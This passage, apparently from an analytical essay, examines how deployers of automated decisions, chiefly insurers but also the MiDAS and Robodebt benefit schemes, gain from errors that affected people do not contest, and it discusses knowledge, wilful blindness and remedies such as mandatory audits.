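| TikTok moderation, EU | about 9% | 46% |
| Snapchat moderation, EU | about 5% | 12% |
| YouTube Content ID claims, worldwide, 2025 | 0.5% | 67% |

Trujillo and colleagues found serious inconsistencies in the platforms' reports. Some of the complaints also came from users who had reported a post that the platform left up, so the real contest rates for removals are probably lower.

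A user who loses her complaint can go to an independent dispute body, but almost nobody does. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, against 45 million internal complaints with a known outcome. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, but this is not strong evidence of error because a platform can lose by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that this body rules for the user if the platform does not send it the disputed post. Such defaults made up 72% of its decisions in the year to March 2026. When it could examine a removed post, it overturned the removal 52% of the time.

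*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 245 of whom had chosen not to appeal. Some of them didn't know how, and others thought no one would reply. Users who did appeal often complained that they never got an answer.

Failing to contest a claim harms people most directly in US debt collection. A company that says someone owes it money can sue, and if she doesn't respond, the court usually gives the company a default judgment without testing its evidence. The company can then often take money from her wages or bank account. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020) found that over the previous decade, more than 70% of debt-collection lawsuits ended in default judgments in the places with data. Fewer than one in ten defendants had a lawyer. Many defendants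 probably did owe the money, but some companies sue over debts they bought from others, using incomplete records. A default judgment leaves any mistake about the amount or the person uncorrected.

### Created and found barriers

A deployer writes the refusal letter and designs the appeal, though it does not control other obstacles such as a customer's illness or lack of spare time. Cass Sunstein's *Sludge* (2021) uses its title for friction that stops people from getting what they want, such as needless forms and long waits. Sunstein accepts that some friction serves a purpose, such as preventing fraud. Under the DSA, platforms may stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly file plainly unfounded ones, and Maynard counts 1.5 million such suspensions by YouTube in six months. These suspensions may be reasonable protection against spam, or they may shut out some users with good cases.

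Other barriers are harder to defend. Appeals Centre Europe, which has an interest in receiving more disputes, complains that platforms barely tell users that dispute bodies exist. It received eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in about seven months, although Pinterest reported 169 million moderation decisions in the second half of 2025. It also received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta, which owns both platforms, sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of them. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals.

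Some people don't know they can appeal, partly because of how they are told about the decision. US insurers must already mention state help programmes in their refusal letters where such programmes exist. Connecticut also made insurers put a plain-language notice about its programme on the front page, and Pollitz and colleagues report that more patients then contacted the programme's office. The layout of the earlier letters therefore seems to have left some patients unaware of their right to appeal.

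Someone who profits from an error must correct it even if they didn't create the barrier that keeps the other person from contesting it. Suppose a shopkeeper accidentally gives a customer ten dollars too little change, then notices that she can't see well enough to count it. He must still hand over the ten dollars, because her poor eyesight gives him no right to keep them. A second shopkeeper who makes the same mistake and hides the receipt so that his customer can't check deserves more blame, because he has also deceived her.

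An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim still owes the patient money under the policy, even if she is too ill to appeal and the insurer did not cause her illness. Because of that debt, it cannot defend itself as a bystander fairly could, by appealing to the common view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The defence is stronger for a platform that removes a harmless post, since the platform may never have promised to host it.

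A barrier to appeal can also be evidence of motive if the deployer created it. If an insurer learns its error rate and then moves the appeal instructions to the last page, a court has some evidence of what the insurer wanted. It has no such evidence if the barrier is that customers happen to be ill.

### What silence can show

A person who doesn't contest a decision may agree with it, have given up, or not know that she can object. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* cites the company's low level of disputes. Some of the uploaders who don't dispute a decision must agree with it, since many know that they used someone else's song.

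Agreement seems rarer among patients. Gupta also asked people why they had not challenged an insurer's refusal of care their doctor had recommended. Forty-five per cent were unsure of their right to appeal, 40% did not know whom to contact and 23% had no time. Anyone who agreed with the insurer would have had to choose "some other reason", which only 5% chose. People tend to choose from the reasons listed, so the true share who agreed may be higher.

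A deployer could learn more about why people don't appeal by making appeals easier and tracking how often the new appellants win. If they win about as often as earlier appellants did, many people who stayed silent had good cases. If they mostly lose, more of those people either agreed with the decision or realistically expected to lose. Medicare Advantage appeals rose after 2019 with no fall in the overturn rate, which suggests that many had good cases, though nobody ran this as an experiment. Connecticut's new notice could have tested this, but Pollitz and colleagues report only that more cases arrived, not how many of those patients won.

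## How uncontested errors become profit

An insurer that pays for something the policy does not cover loses the money. When it refuses something the policy does cover, the patient pays the bill or goes without the treatment, and the insurer loses money only if someone objects.

### What a wrong refusal costs the insurer

Suppose the policy covers a claim worth *V*. Paying it costs the insurer *V*. If the insurer refuses, the patient or her doctor contests the refusal with probability *c*, and the insurer reverses a contested refusal with probability *w*. Every contest also costs the insurer *K* in staff time, whoever wins. On average, the wrong refusal costs the insurer:

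*c* · (*w* · *V* + *K*)

Here *c* and *w* are the rates for wrong refusals only, which may differ from the rates for all refusals.

Suppose the invented insurer's claims are worth $10,000 each instead of $1,000. One in ten wrongly refused patients appeals, nine in ten of those appeals succeed, and each appeal costs $500 to handle. A wrong refusal then costs the insurer an average of 0.1 × ($9,000 + $500), or $950. Paying the claim would have cost $10,000, so the insurer saves an average of $9,050 per wrong refusal, or $3.62 million a year across its 400 wrong refusals.

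*Beyond the Storm* (Kalda, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar calculation to home insurance. In its model, every customer whose claim is rejected goes to court and wins with probability *α*, and losing costs the insurer *κ* times the claim because of legal fees. Rejecting a claim saves money as long as *κ* · *α* is below 1. For example, if a lost case costs one and a half times the claim, the insurer gains if customers win less than two-thirds of the time. Unlike the simpler calculation, the model also includes the sales an insurer loses when it rejects more claims.

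The share of refusals that insurers reverse depends heavily on who has to object. Based on KFF's figures for 2024, insurers reversed about 9% of all prior authorization refusals in Medicare Advantage. The federal audit of 2019 is a better basis for estimating what insurers save from wrong refusals because it identified which refusals were wrong. Insurers had reversed about 21% of those within three months. At that rate, wrongly refusing a $10,000 treatment would save an insurer about $7,800 on average.

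Insurers reverse many more refusals after treatment, because the doctor or hospital has already done the work and wants the money. *Variation in medical claim denials* (Weinreb and Landon, 2026) analysed 234 million claims from 2019. Medicare Advantage insurers eventually paid 61%, by value, of the claims they had first refused from doctors and other clinicians. Becker's *17% of Medicare Advantage claims are denied; 57% are overturned* reports on a similar study, in which doctors and hospitals still lost 7.2% of the total they billed. Insurers will have been right to refuse some of that money.

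### How many people would have to contest

If more people contest, the insurer saves less. With the other numbers unchanged:

| Wrongly refused patients who contest | Cost of each wrong refusal | Saving on each | Saving on 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $95 | $9,905 | $3.96 million |
| 10% | $950 | $9,050 | $3.62 million |
| 50% | $4,750 | $5,250 | $2.1 million |
| 90% | $8,550 | $1,450 | $580,000 |
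| 100% | $9,500 | $500 | $200,000 |

The insurer gains even if every patient appeals. The gain would disappear at a contest rate of *V* / (*w* · *V* + *K*), which here is $10,000 / $9,500, or 105%. An insurer that loses an appeal pays only what it already owed, and one appeal in ten fails even though the patient is right. The gain can disappear only if handling an appeal costs at least as much as the insurer saves from failed appeals, an average of $1,000 per appeal in this example, or if a penalty makes losing more expensive than paying on time.

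Refusing valid claims stops being profitable at a lower contest rate when the claims are small, because an appeal costs $500 to handle whatever the amount at stake. The threshold is 39% of patients for a $300 claim and 7.5% for a $40 claim.

*Fragmented Insurance and Billing Frictions* (League, Shepard and Wagner, 2026) found that private insurers refused 13% to 15% of the items billed to them in claims from Massachusetts between 2013 and 2020. They refused cheap, routine services such as blood draws much more often than expensive procedures, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they chose their refusals to save money in this way. They also did not single out sicker patients. In 28% of refusals, the insurer turned down that procedure more than 80% of the time, so the doctor's office could have predicted the result. The refusal rate also rose by about five percentage points when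 patients changed insurers, often because the doctor had billed the old one.

Many of these refusals were probably correct under the insurer's rules, and League and colleagues blame the number of insurers with different rules more than any plan to save money. Refusing small claims can still be profitable if nobody contests the refusals. *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, by Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues, found that doctors are more likely to resubmit a refused claim when more money is at stake. But the Massachusetts evidence is a good reason not to infer a motive from the sum, which gives the insurer's gain from leaving an error alone, whatever caused the error.

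### Choosing the threshold

Like the bank with its loans, an insurer can set a threshold and pay only the claims whose probability *p* of being valid is above it. Suppose each wrong payment costs the insurer $10,000 and each wrong refusal does harm worth *H* to the patient. The threshold that minimises total harm is:

$10,000 / ($10,000 + *H*)

If the patient also loses $10,000, the insurer should pay every claim that is more than 50% likely to be valid. If going without treatment causes her another $30,000 of harm, *H* is $40,000 and the threshold falls to 20%.

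Refusing a claim that is certainly valid costs the insurer $950 on average, and paying it costs $10,000, so an insurer that counted only these costs would refuse every claim. Real insurers pay most claims, partly because customers would otherwise leave. Suppose that each wrong refusal also costs the insurer $11,550 in lost business, for a total of $12,500. The insurer then pays only when *p* × $12,500 is more than $10,000, which means when *p* is above 80%. It refuses claims that are between 50% and 80% likely to be valid, although paying them would do less harm overall, even if a wrongly refused patient loses only the money.

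The same prediction can therefore lead to different decisions. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical insurer that covers a heart scan if the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2%. For one patient, a model that considers all her possible diagnoses estimates the risk at 5.57%, so the insurer approves the scan. If the insurer instead uses a rule based only on the diagnosis code on the request, it can refuse the same patient on the same model output, because the code leaves out less likely but more dangerous diagnoses. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), a record of discussions among researchers at a symposium, states that insurers' models "can be tuned to hit targeted rates", but does not show that any particular insurer has done this.

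Asymmetric costs also affect which improvements a deployer will buy. Suppose one vendor offers the invented insurer a model that avoids 100 wrong refusals, and another offers an equally accurate model that avoids 100 wrong payments. If the insurer loses no business over wrong refusals, the first model costs it $905,000 in lost savings before the vendor's fee, while the second saves it $1 million. If each wrong refusal loses the insurer $11,550 in business, the first model is worth buying, but it saves only $250,000, a quarter as much as the second.

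### Harms that a late payment does not undo

The calculation leaves out harm that a reversal does not undo. The insurer eventually pays the $10,000, but the patient may have got worse while she waited. *Patient Perspectives on Prior Authorization for Cancer Care* cites a survey of 730 cancer doctors. Nearly a third said that prior authorization had led to a serious problem for a patient, such as a hospital stay or permanent disability, and 7% said it had contributed to a death. The answers rest on the doctors' own judgements about cause and cover the whole process, including waits that ended in approval.

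An insurer has a reason to avoid dangerous refusals, because a patient who gets worse may need more expensive care, and the insurer may have to pay for some of it. That reason is weaker if the patient soon moves to another insurer, as about one in ten people in the Massachusetts data did each year. It is weaker still for a company that sells only drug coverage, because someone else pays the hospital.

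Delay also costs policyholders money. *Strategic Claim Payment Delays?* (Jotikasthira, Kartasheva and colleagues, 2025) studied US insurers that cover risks such as damage to homes and cars and injuries at work. In the lines of business studied, payment took about a year on average. A household that borrowed on a credit card while waiting, at 14% to 25% interest, would lose the equivalent of 12% to 19% of its claim. Much of that wait may be legitimate, because some claims take time to investigate. Either way, the insurer can use the money until it pays, which is much like having an interest-free loan from its customers.

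### Insurers under financial pressure

Some evidence suggests that insurers do respond to these incentives. Jotikasthira and colleagues found that in the year after unexpected losses from catastrophes such as hurricanes, insurers paid more slowly and refused more claims in unrelated business, such as workplace injuries. Different staff usually handle those claims, so a backlog is an unlikely explanation. The slowdown was modest. Insurers with very high catastrophe losses paid almost 3% less of their other claims in the first year than insurers with very low catastrophe losses.

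Insurers slowed payments less when their customers had begun to complain more. A large rise in complaints upheld by regulators cut the slowdown by about half. Complaints also seemed to restrain refusals, but only when the analysis included complaints that regulators had not upheld. Insurers that did more of their business in states with penalties for late payment did not pay noticeably faster. Jotikasthira and colleagues leave open whether any of these delays broke the law.

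Kalda and colleagues found a related pattern at Citizens, a non-profit, state-backed home insurer in Florida, using records of more than four million properties from 2002 to 2023. After a hurricane, Citizens rejected slightly fewer claims in the counties the storm hit and more in the counties it missed. In their model, this happens because Citizens is more likely to lose in court over severe storm damage, which is easy to prove. In the counties the storm missed, richer neighbourhoods paid higher premiums while poorer ones had more claims rejected.

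People in those counties did not file more claims, and they went to court more often where rejections rose, which makes fraud a less likely explanation for the extra rejections. The data do not show how many of the rejections were wrong. The studies also do not isolate the effect of automated models, so they are evidence about insurers' incentives, not about any particular system.

### The case for cheap first decisions

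An insurer could accept this arithmetic and still defend quick, imperfect first decisions. Expert review is expensive, and customers pay for it through premiums. If most refusals are correct, it makes sense to save the experts for the refusals that people contest. The effort of contesting a refusal may even be useful if it mainly deters people who would have gained little from the treatment.

Expert review is expensive, but the insurer would need to review only its refusals. At $300 per review, the invented insurer could check all 1,000 for $300,000 and find $4 million that it owed. Federal auditors found that 13% of refused prior authorizations were wrong. At that error rate and review cost, checking every refusal costs less than the errors are worth if the average treatment costs more than about $2,300. For $40 blood tests, review would cost more than the errors are worth even if 40% of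 the refusals were wrong. Cost is therefore a good reason not to review refusals of small claims, but a poor reason not to review refusals of hospital care.

Appeals do direct attention to some of the right cases. Dunn and colleagues followed the billing of 90 million visits to US doctors between 2013 and 2015 and found that doctors were more likely to resubmit claims when they had a better chance of getting paid. But insurers left most of the wrong refusals in the federal audit uncorrected. The ability to contest also varies for reasons unrelated to who is right. Weinreb and Landon found that insurers refused 13.6% of claims from clinicians with many low-income patients and 9.2% of claims from others. Insurers also eventually paid a smaller share of the refused claims from the first group. Weaker billing departments could explain these gaps, but so could differences in the care or the billing.

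Even in court, the decision to appeal depends on more than who is right. *The Economics of Appeals*, a theoretical paper, concludes that plaintiffs in civil cases tend to be reluctant to appeal, while defendants lean towards it.

Decisions that are cheap to make can also shift costs to other people. Dunn and colleagues found that lost payments and the cost of arguing over bills came to 17.6% of the value of a typical visit under Medicaid, compared with 4.7% under Medicare and 2.4% under private insurance. Among doctors who moved between states, a ten-point rise in these losses lowered the chance of accepting Medicaid patients by 0.8 percentage points, slightly more than a typical cut in fees would. Patients can therefore lose access to a doctor because an insurer refused to pay for other patients' care.

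Dunn and colleagues estimate that Medicaid could refuse 20% fewer claims and pay 10% lower fees while keeping as many doctors and saving $10 a visit. They did not measure whether refusals deter fraud or wasteful care. If that deterrence is worth more than $10 a visit, the refusals may be worth their cost.

### Does hassle screen out the right people?

*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether hassle screens out low-value care. It studies low-income patients in Medicare's drug programme from 2007 to 2015. Medicare assigns many of these patients to a private plan at random, and plans differ in which drugs need prior authorization, so comparing patients in the same region and year shows how the requirement affects a drug's use. The patients paid almost nothing for covered drugs, so price did not confound the comparison.

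In theory, prior authorization can screen patients well. A doctor fills in the form only if she thinks the drug is worth the effort, and the insurer also learns about the patient's condition from her answers. If the burden on her is about as large as the drug's cost to society, and she weighs the patient's benefit as heavily as her own time, she will request the drug only for patients who value it above its cost. If she gives her own time more weight, some patients who need the drug will not get it.

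Prior authorization reduced the use of a drug by 26.9%. About half of the patients it deterred took a related drug, and the other half took nothing. The restrictions saved $96 per patient per year, or 3.6% of drug spending, and added about $10 in paperwork costs. The insurers were fairly selective about which drugs they restricted. Extending the requirement to every drug would have cost more in extra paperwork than it saved.

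Whether patients lost more than the $86 left after paperwork costs depends on which patients went without the drugs. Brot and colleagues estimated what the lost drugs were worth to patients from the behaviour of a similar group whose drug prices had fallen to almost zero. If the restrictions deterred only the patients who valued the drugs least, the loss was about $56 per patient per year, and society gained about $30. If they deterred patients at random, the loss was about $207, and society was worse off by about $121. Society therefore gains only if the screening is much closer to perfect than to random. The estimated health effects were too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or a real benefit.

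In *Ban Prior Authorization*, a paper for an advocacy group, Garden-Monheit and Freer argue that insurers have a conflict of interest because they profit from denying care and often have their own affiliates decide the requests. The conflict is real, but Brot and colleagues' results don't settle whether a ban is justified, at least for these drugs. A ban would raise costs, and it's unclear whether patients would gain enough to make up for it.

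The results also give only limited support to relying on appeals. Brot and colleagues note that earlier studies tended to find that hurdles patients must clear themselves deter people with a lot to gain. They suggest that prior authorization works better because the doctor's form gives the insurer information. An insurer that refuses first and waits for an appeal gets that information only from people who manage to object.

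Another argument for making claims difficult is that it can deter fraud. *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2014) uses a theoretical model to show that some nitpicking can benefit society. If an insurer can find reasons to pay a little less on honest claims, investigating claims becomes more profitable, so it investigates more and fewer people commit fraud. But the insurer in the model pays less only on claims it has checked, so the argument gives little support to an insurer that refuses claims quickly and checks them only if someone complains.

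The insurer also still owes what the policy promises, even when claiming it is a hassle. Some customers might sensibly agree in advance to a cheaper policy with a rougher claims process, but they could make that choice properly only if they knew how often the insurer wrongly refuses claims. Otherwise, customers who are bad at objecting may subsidise those who are good at it. This happens in Jotikasthira and colleagues' model, where less sophisticated customers pay the same premium as the rest because neither group can predict how the insurer will treat them.

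### When the defence holds

A deployer can justify spending little on the accuracy of its first decisions when contesting is easy, the people who contest are the ones it wronged, and delay does little damage. Suppose a bank's fraud filter blocks a card payment and immediately texts the customer. She replies "yes", tries again, and the payment goes through. Almost every customer who made a genuine payment will reply, and almost no thief will be able to. The bank can use a fairly inaccurate filter because each mistake delays a genuine payment by about a minute.

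The bank also gains almost nothing from its mistakes, since nearly all of them are reversed at once. More generally, the easier it is for people to get wrong decisions reversed, the less a deployer can earn from them. An insurer that wants to rely on this defence could offer a one-click appeal for small claims, and audit a random sample of uncontested refusals to check that few are wrong. A one-click appeal would not be enough for a hospital patient waiting for a place in a nursing facility. She may be too ill to use it, and winning a month later does not give her back the weeks of rehabilitation she missed.

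## What it means to know of errors and tolerate them

An uncontested error saves an insurer the same amount whether or not the insurer knows about it. What the insurer knew affects how much blame it deserves and, in many areas of law, how much it has to pay. But "knowing" can mean several things, and in some of the worst cases the insurer stops just short of knowing.

| State of mind | What it would look like at the invented insurer |
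|---|---|
| Knowledge of particular errors | A doctor re-reads one patient's file and finds that the policy covered her, and the insurer leaves the refusal in place |
| Statistical knowledge | An audit shows that about 400 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, but not which ones |
| Wilful blindness | Managers strongly suspect that many refusals are wrong and cancel the audit so as not to find out |
| Reckless disregard | Staff warn of a serious risk that the model refuses valid claims, and managers carry on regardless |
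| Negligence | Nobody suspects a problem, but an inexpensive check would have revealed it |

The distinctions used here between wilful blindness, recklessness and negligence come from the US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a rival's deep fryer abroad, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its looks. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. He found none, and Pentalpha started selling its fryer. The Court held that Pentalpha counted as knowing about the patent because it was wilfully blind. A wilfully blind defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A reckless defendant only knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one should have known of the risk but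 didn't.

According to the law firm Finnegan, the Court could see only one motive for withholding the information from the lawyer, to be able to deny knowledge later. An insurer would resemble Pentalpha if it hired an outside auditor and hid its appeal results from him, but not if it merely never got around to an audit, because it would have taken no deliberate step. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Whether the ruling applies to a deployer depends on the law the deployer is accused of breaking.

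Statistical knowledge is harder to classify. A firm that digs a long tunnel may be practically certain that somebody will get hurt, yet few people would say that it knowingly injures its workers. But the firm cannot find out in advance who will be hurt, whereas the insurer's 400 wrong refusals have already happened and it has the files. If a review costs $300, the insurer can find out for that amount whether it wronged a particular patient. That brings statistical knowledge of past decisions close to knowledge of particular errors.

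### What a 90% overturn rate gives notice of

Suppose the insurer has no audit and learns of errors only through appeals. It refused 1,000 claims worth $10,000 each. Fifty patients appealed and 45 won. If those reversals were right, the insurer knows of 45 particular errors but almost nothing about the 950 refusals that nobody appealed. Their error rate could be much lower, perhaps one in twelve, as the federal audit suggested for Medicare Advantage in 2019.

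The 90% is therefore notice of a risk. Whether it creates a duty to sample the other refusals depends on what a sample costs and what is at stake. The US judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known test for negligence in 1947, under which a person is careless if she fails to take a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* · *L*

If one in twelve of the 950 uncontested refusals is wrong, the insurer owes 79 patients $790,000. Reviewing a random 100 files would cost $30,000, and reviewing all 950 would cost $285,000. An insurer that does neither is careless by Hand's test. If the refusals were for $40 blood tests, the insurer would owe only about $3,200, and even the 100-file review would cost nearly ten times as much. The amount at stake matters more here than whether the overturn rate is 90% or 60%.

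The reasons for the reversals matter too. If the 45 patients won by sending in new documents, their cases are weak evidence about anyone else's. If they won because the model ignores a certain kind of scan, everyone else refused for that reason probably has a good claim, and the insurer can search its files for them.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using an automated system called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect benefit fraud. A 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Although the system had no way of judging intent, it determined that she had intentionally committed fraud if she didn't answer within 10 or 14 days. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even if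 she said she hadn't meant to give false information.

The claimant then had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS issued a demand for the money with interest and a penalty of up to four times the sum. If she didn't pay, the agency could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages. Silence therefore counted against her both when she didn't answer the questionnaire and when she didn't appeal, and many claimants learned of the finding only after the deadline had passed. A consultant had advised the agency to redesign the questionnaire so that people wouldn't think answering was voluntary, and to have an examiner review the system's decisions. The redesigned questionnaire still included no warning that failing to answer would lead to a finding of fraud.

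Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in under two years, and that the state re-examined some of them and found 93% were wrong. The fund that received penalties and interest had grown from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

The 93% covers only about 22,000 of the findings, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc.* (Sixth Circuit, 2019). The agency then reviewed about 28,000 more. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If that rate held for all 28,000, about 34,000 of the 50,000 findings were wrong, or two in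 three.

The state had an earlier warning in February 2016, when its auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings had survived. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) calls this a "92% error rate", but it is the overturn rate among appealed findings. That figure turned out to match the error rate in the first batch almost exactly and to be nearly double the rate in the second. It gave the state more than enough reason to check the rest of the findings.

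It is less clear what the people in charge knew. According to a 2021 opinion by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, an agency lawyer testified that he had recommended against the rules that produced fraud findings and that nobody acted on his advice, though it is unclear whether he told the current director or her predecessor. The director testified that she knew of no "issues" with MiDAS, despite bad press. She had the automatic findings switched off around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

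On this evidence, the agency was at least negligent before the staff warnings, and reckless if the lawyer's advice reached its leadership. The director deserves some credit for acting on the warnings. But switching off the model did nothing for people already wronged, and the agency continued to collect. It kept taking one woman's wages and tax refunds until July 2016, five months after the auditor's figures came out. She admitted misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake. The state later agreed in a court settlement to suspend collection and review the old findings.

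### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging would assign her $1,000 in every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden $13,000. The government would ask her to prove otherwise and send her a debt notice if she couldn't.

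Averaging was also legally flawed, because benefits depended on what a person actually earned each fortnight. In November 2014, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. There is no evidence that this advice reached the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, at the time. Social Services did raise the legal problem with Human Services before Cabinet considered the plan, but the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

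The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated how this happened. In its preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" and described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the policy department while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who handles complaints against government, during a 2017 investigation. The report cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

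One of those four was the chief lawyer at Human Services. The Royal Commission had found that she dishonestly held back advice because senior officials didn't want it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed. She had recommended a full legal review in January 2017, but a more senior official decided against it. She said she would have pressed harder if she had believed there was "a real problem", and the Anti-Corruption Commission accepted this. It noted that the Ombudsman, whom another official had misled, later concluded that the scheme was lawful.

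A large organisation can therefore behave as if it were wilfully blind even when no one person in it meets the test for wilful blindness. The lawyer had doubts and asked for a review, but the official who turned it down may not have shared those doubts. One department held the legal advice, while the other had the record of what happened when people challenged their debts.

According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, a tribunal rejected averaged debts in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in 114, an overturn rate of 79%. The 114 decisions were made without considering the relevant law. The department did not appeal the decisions it lost on this point to the tribunal's higher tier. The inquiry found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and went on averaging everyone else's income.

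The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the head of the department's appeals branch had read neither the leading decision against averaging nor the 2014 advice. She said her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. That is fair, but nobody had to read them all to notice hundreds of losses on the same question. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a system for identifying decisions that raise significant legal issues and sending them to senior officials.

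These losses gave much stronger notice than a high overturn rate usually does, because the leading decisions against Robodebt rejected the method itself, which the department had used on everyone. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about 700 people for each tribunal decision on averaging. Some of these people may have owed something, but the department had no lawful basis for a debt that rested on averaging alone.

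The government stopped relying on averaging alone after its top legal adviser said in September 2019 that parts of the process broke the law. It cancelled the debts and repaid the money. It also agreed to a class action settlement of A$112 million, which predated the Royal Commission's findings. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The total cost has passed A$2.4 billion. The case's financial backer was still fighting over its share in August (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

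### The measurement paradox

If knowing about errors makes a deployer liable, it has a reason not to find out. The usual example of such liability is the litigation over the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. A jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, and the judge cut the sum to $3.5 million. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld the reduced award. It pointed to evidence that Ford knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was dangerous and could have made it safer for a few dollars a car.

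Ford was liable in the Pinto case, *Grimshaw v. Ford*, because it left a known danger in place when the repair was cheap. Most people remember the case for a Ford memo that compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks, $137 million, with the value of the deaths, injuries and burnt cars that prevention would avoid, $49.5 million. Gary Schwartz's *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) shows that the jury never saw this memo. Ford wrote it for a regulator, and it covered leaks in rollovers of American cars generally.

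W. Kip Viscusi tested how people react to such calculations in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). Nearly 500 people eligible for jury service read about a car maker that had left a dangerous design unchanged. Those who read that the company had first weighed the costs and benefits were no more lenient and tended to award more in punitive damages. Awards were higher still against a company that put a higher value on human life, even though doing so would lead it to make safer cars. The larger figure may have given people a higher starting point for the award.

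The study supports the paradox only in part. Its participants read short summaries and did not deliberate as a jury would. The companies in the study also analysed the danger and then left it in place. Leaving it in place may have angered participants more than the analysis did, and the results don't show how a jury would treat a company that measured a problem and fixed it.

The incentive to avoid measuring exists even if juries are perfectly sensible. Suppose the invented insurer has a 10% chance of facing a lawsuit over its 400 wrong refusals, and a court would impose a penalty of $40 million if it knew about the errors and $2 million if it was only negligent. Reviewing all 1,000 refusals costs $300,000. Paying the 400 patients would lose it the $3.62 million it now saves. On average, its choices cost:

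| What the insurer does | Review | Lost savings | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | $0 | $0 | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Looks and keeps the money | $0.3 million | $0 | $4 million | $4.3 million |
| Looks and pays | $0.3 million | $3.62 million | $0 | $3.92 million |

The heavy penalty works on an insurer that has already looked for errors, because paying what it owes then costs less than keeping the money. But not looking costs even less, and raising the penalty for knowledge to $400 million would only give insurers more reason not to look. Wilful blindness doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only those who already strongly suspect the truth and take steps to avoid confirming it.

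One reply is to require every large insurer to audit a random sample of its refusals, so that none can gain by staying ignorant of its errors. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended something similar for government, a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. A deployer could still design a lenient audit, and the cost could be disproportionate for a small firm that makes a few hundred minor decisions a year.

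A regulator can also protect audits that lead to correction. Under a US Environmental Protection Agency policy, a company that finds a pollution violation through regular self-checks, promptly reports it and fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though the agency may still take back what the company gained. But a company could use such protection to hide an audit from the people it wronged. An insurer's audit should therefore be protected only from being used to punish the insurer, and only if the insurer pays. Patients should still be able to use the audit to claim what they are owed.

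The third reply is for courts to presume that an insurer that didn't look knew whatever a reasonable audit would have shown. Not looking would then cost an average of $4 million in the example, slightly more than looking and paying. This may seem harsh on an insurer that honestly saw no reason to check. The presumption could apply only after a warning, such as a run of lost appeals, and the insurer could rebut it by auditing the old files and showing that few refusals were wrong. It needs no inspectors, but it works only if somebody sues, and people who don't appeal are unlikely to sue.

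### Is it wrong if people can appeal?

Some deployers will say that they have done their part by offering a fair appeal. The argument against them has three premises:

1. A deployer owes each affected person the decision that the applicable rules require.
2. If it knows that many of its decisions break those rules, and it can find and correct them at reasonable cost, it must do so.
3. Offering an appeal does not meet that duty if the deployer knows that most of the people it wronged will not use it.

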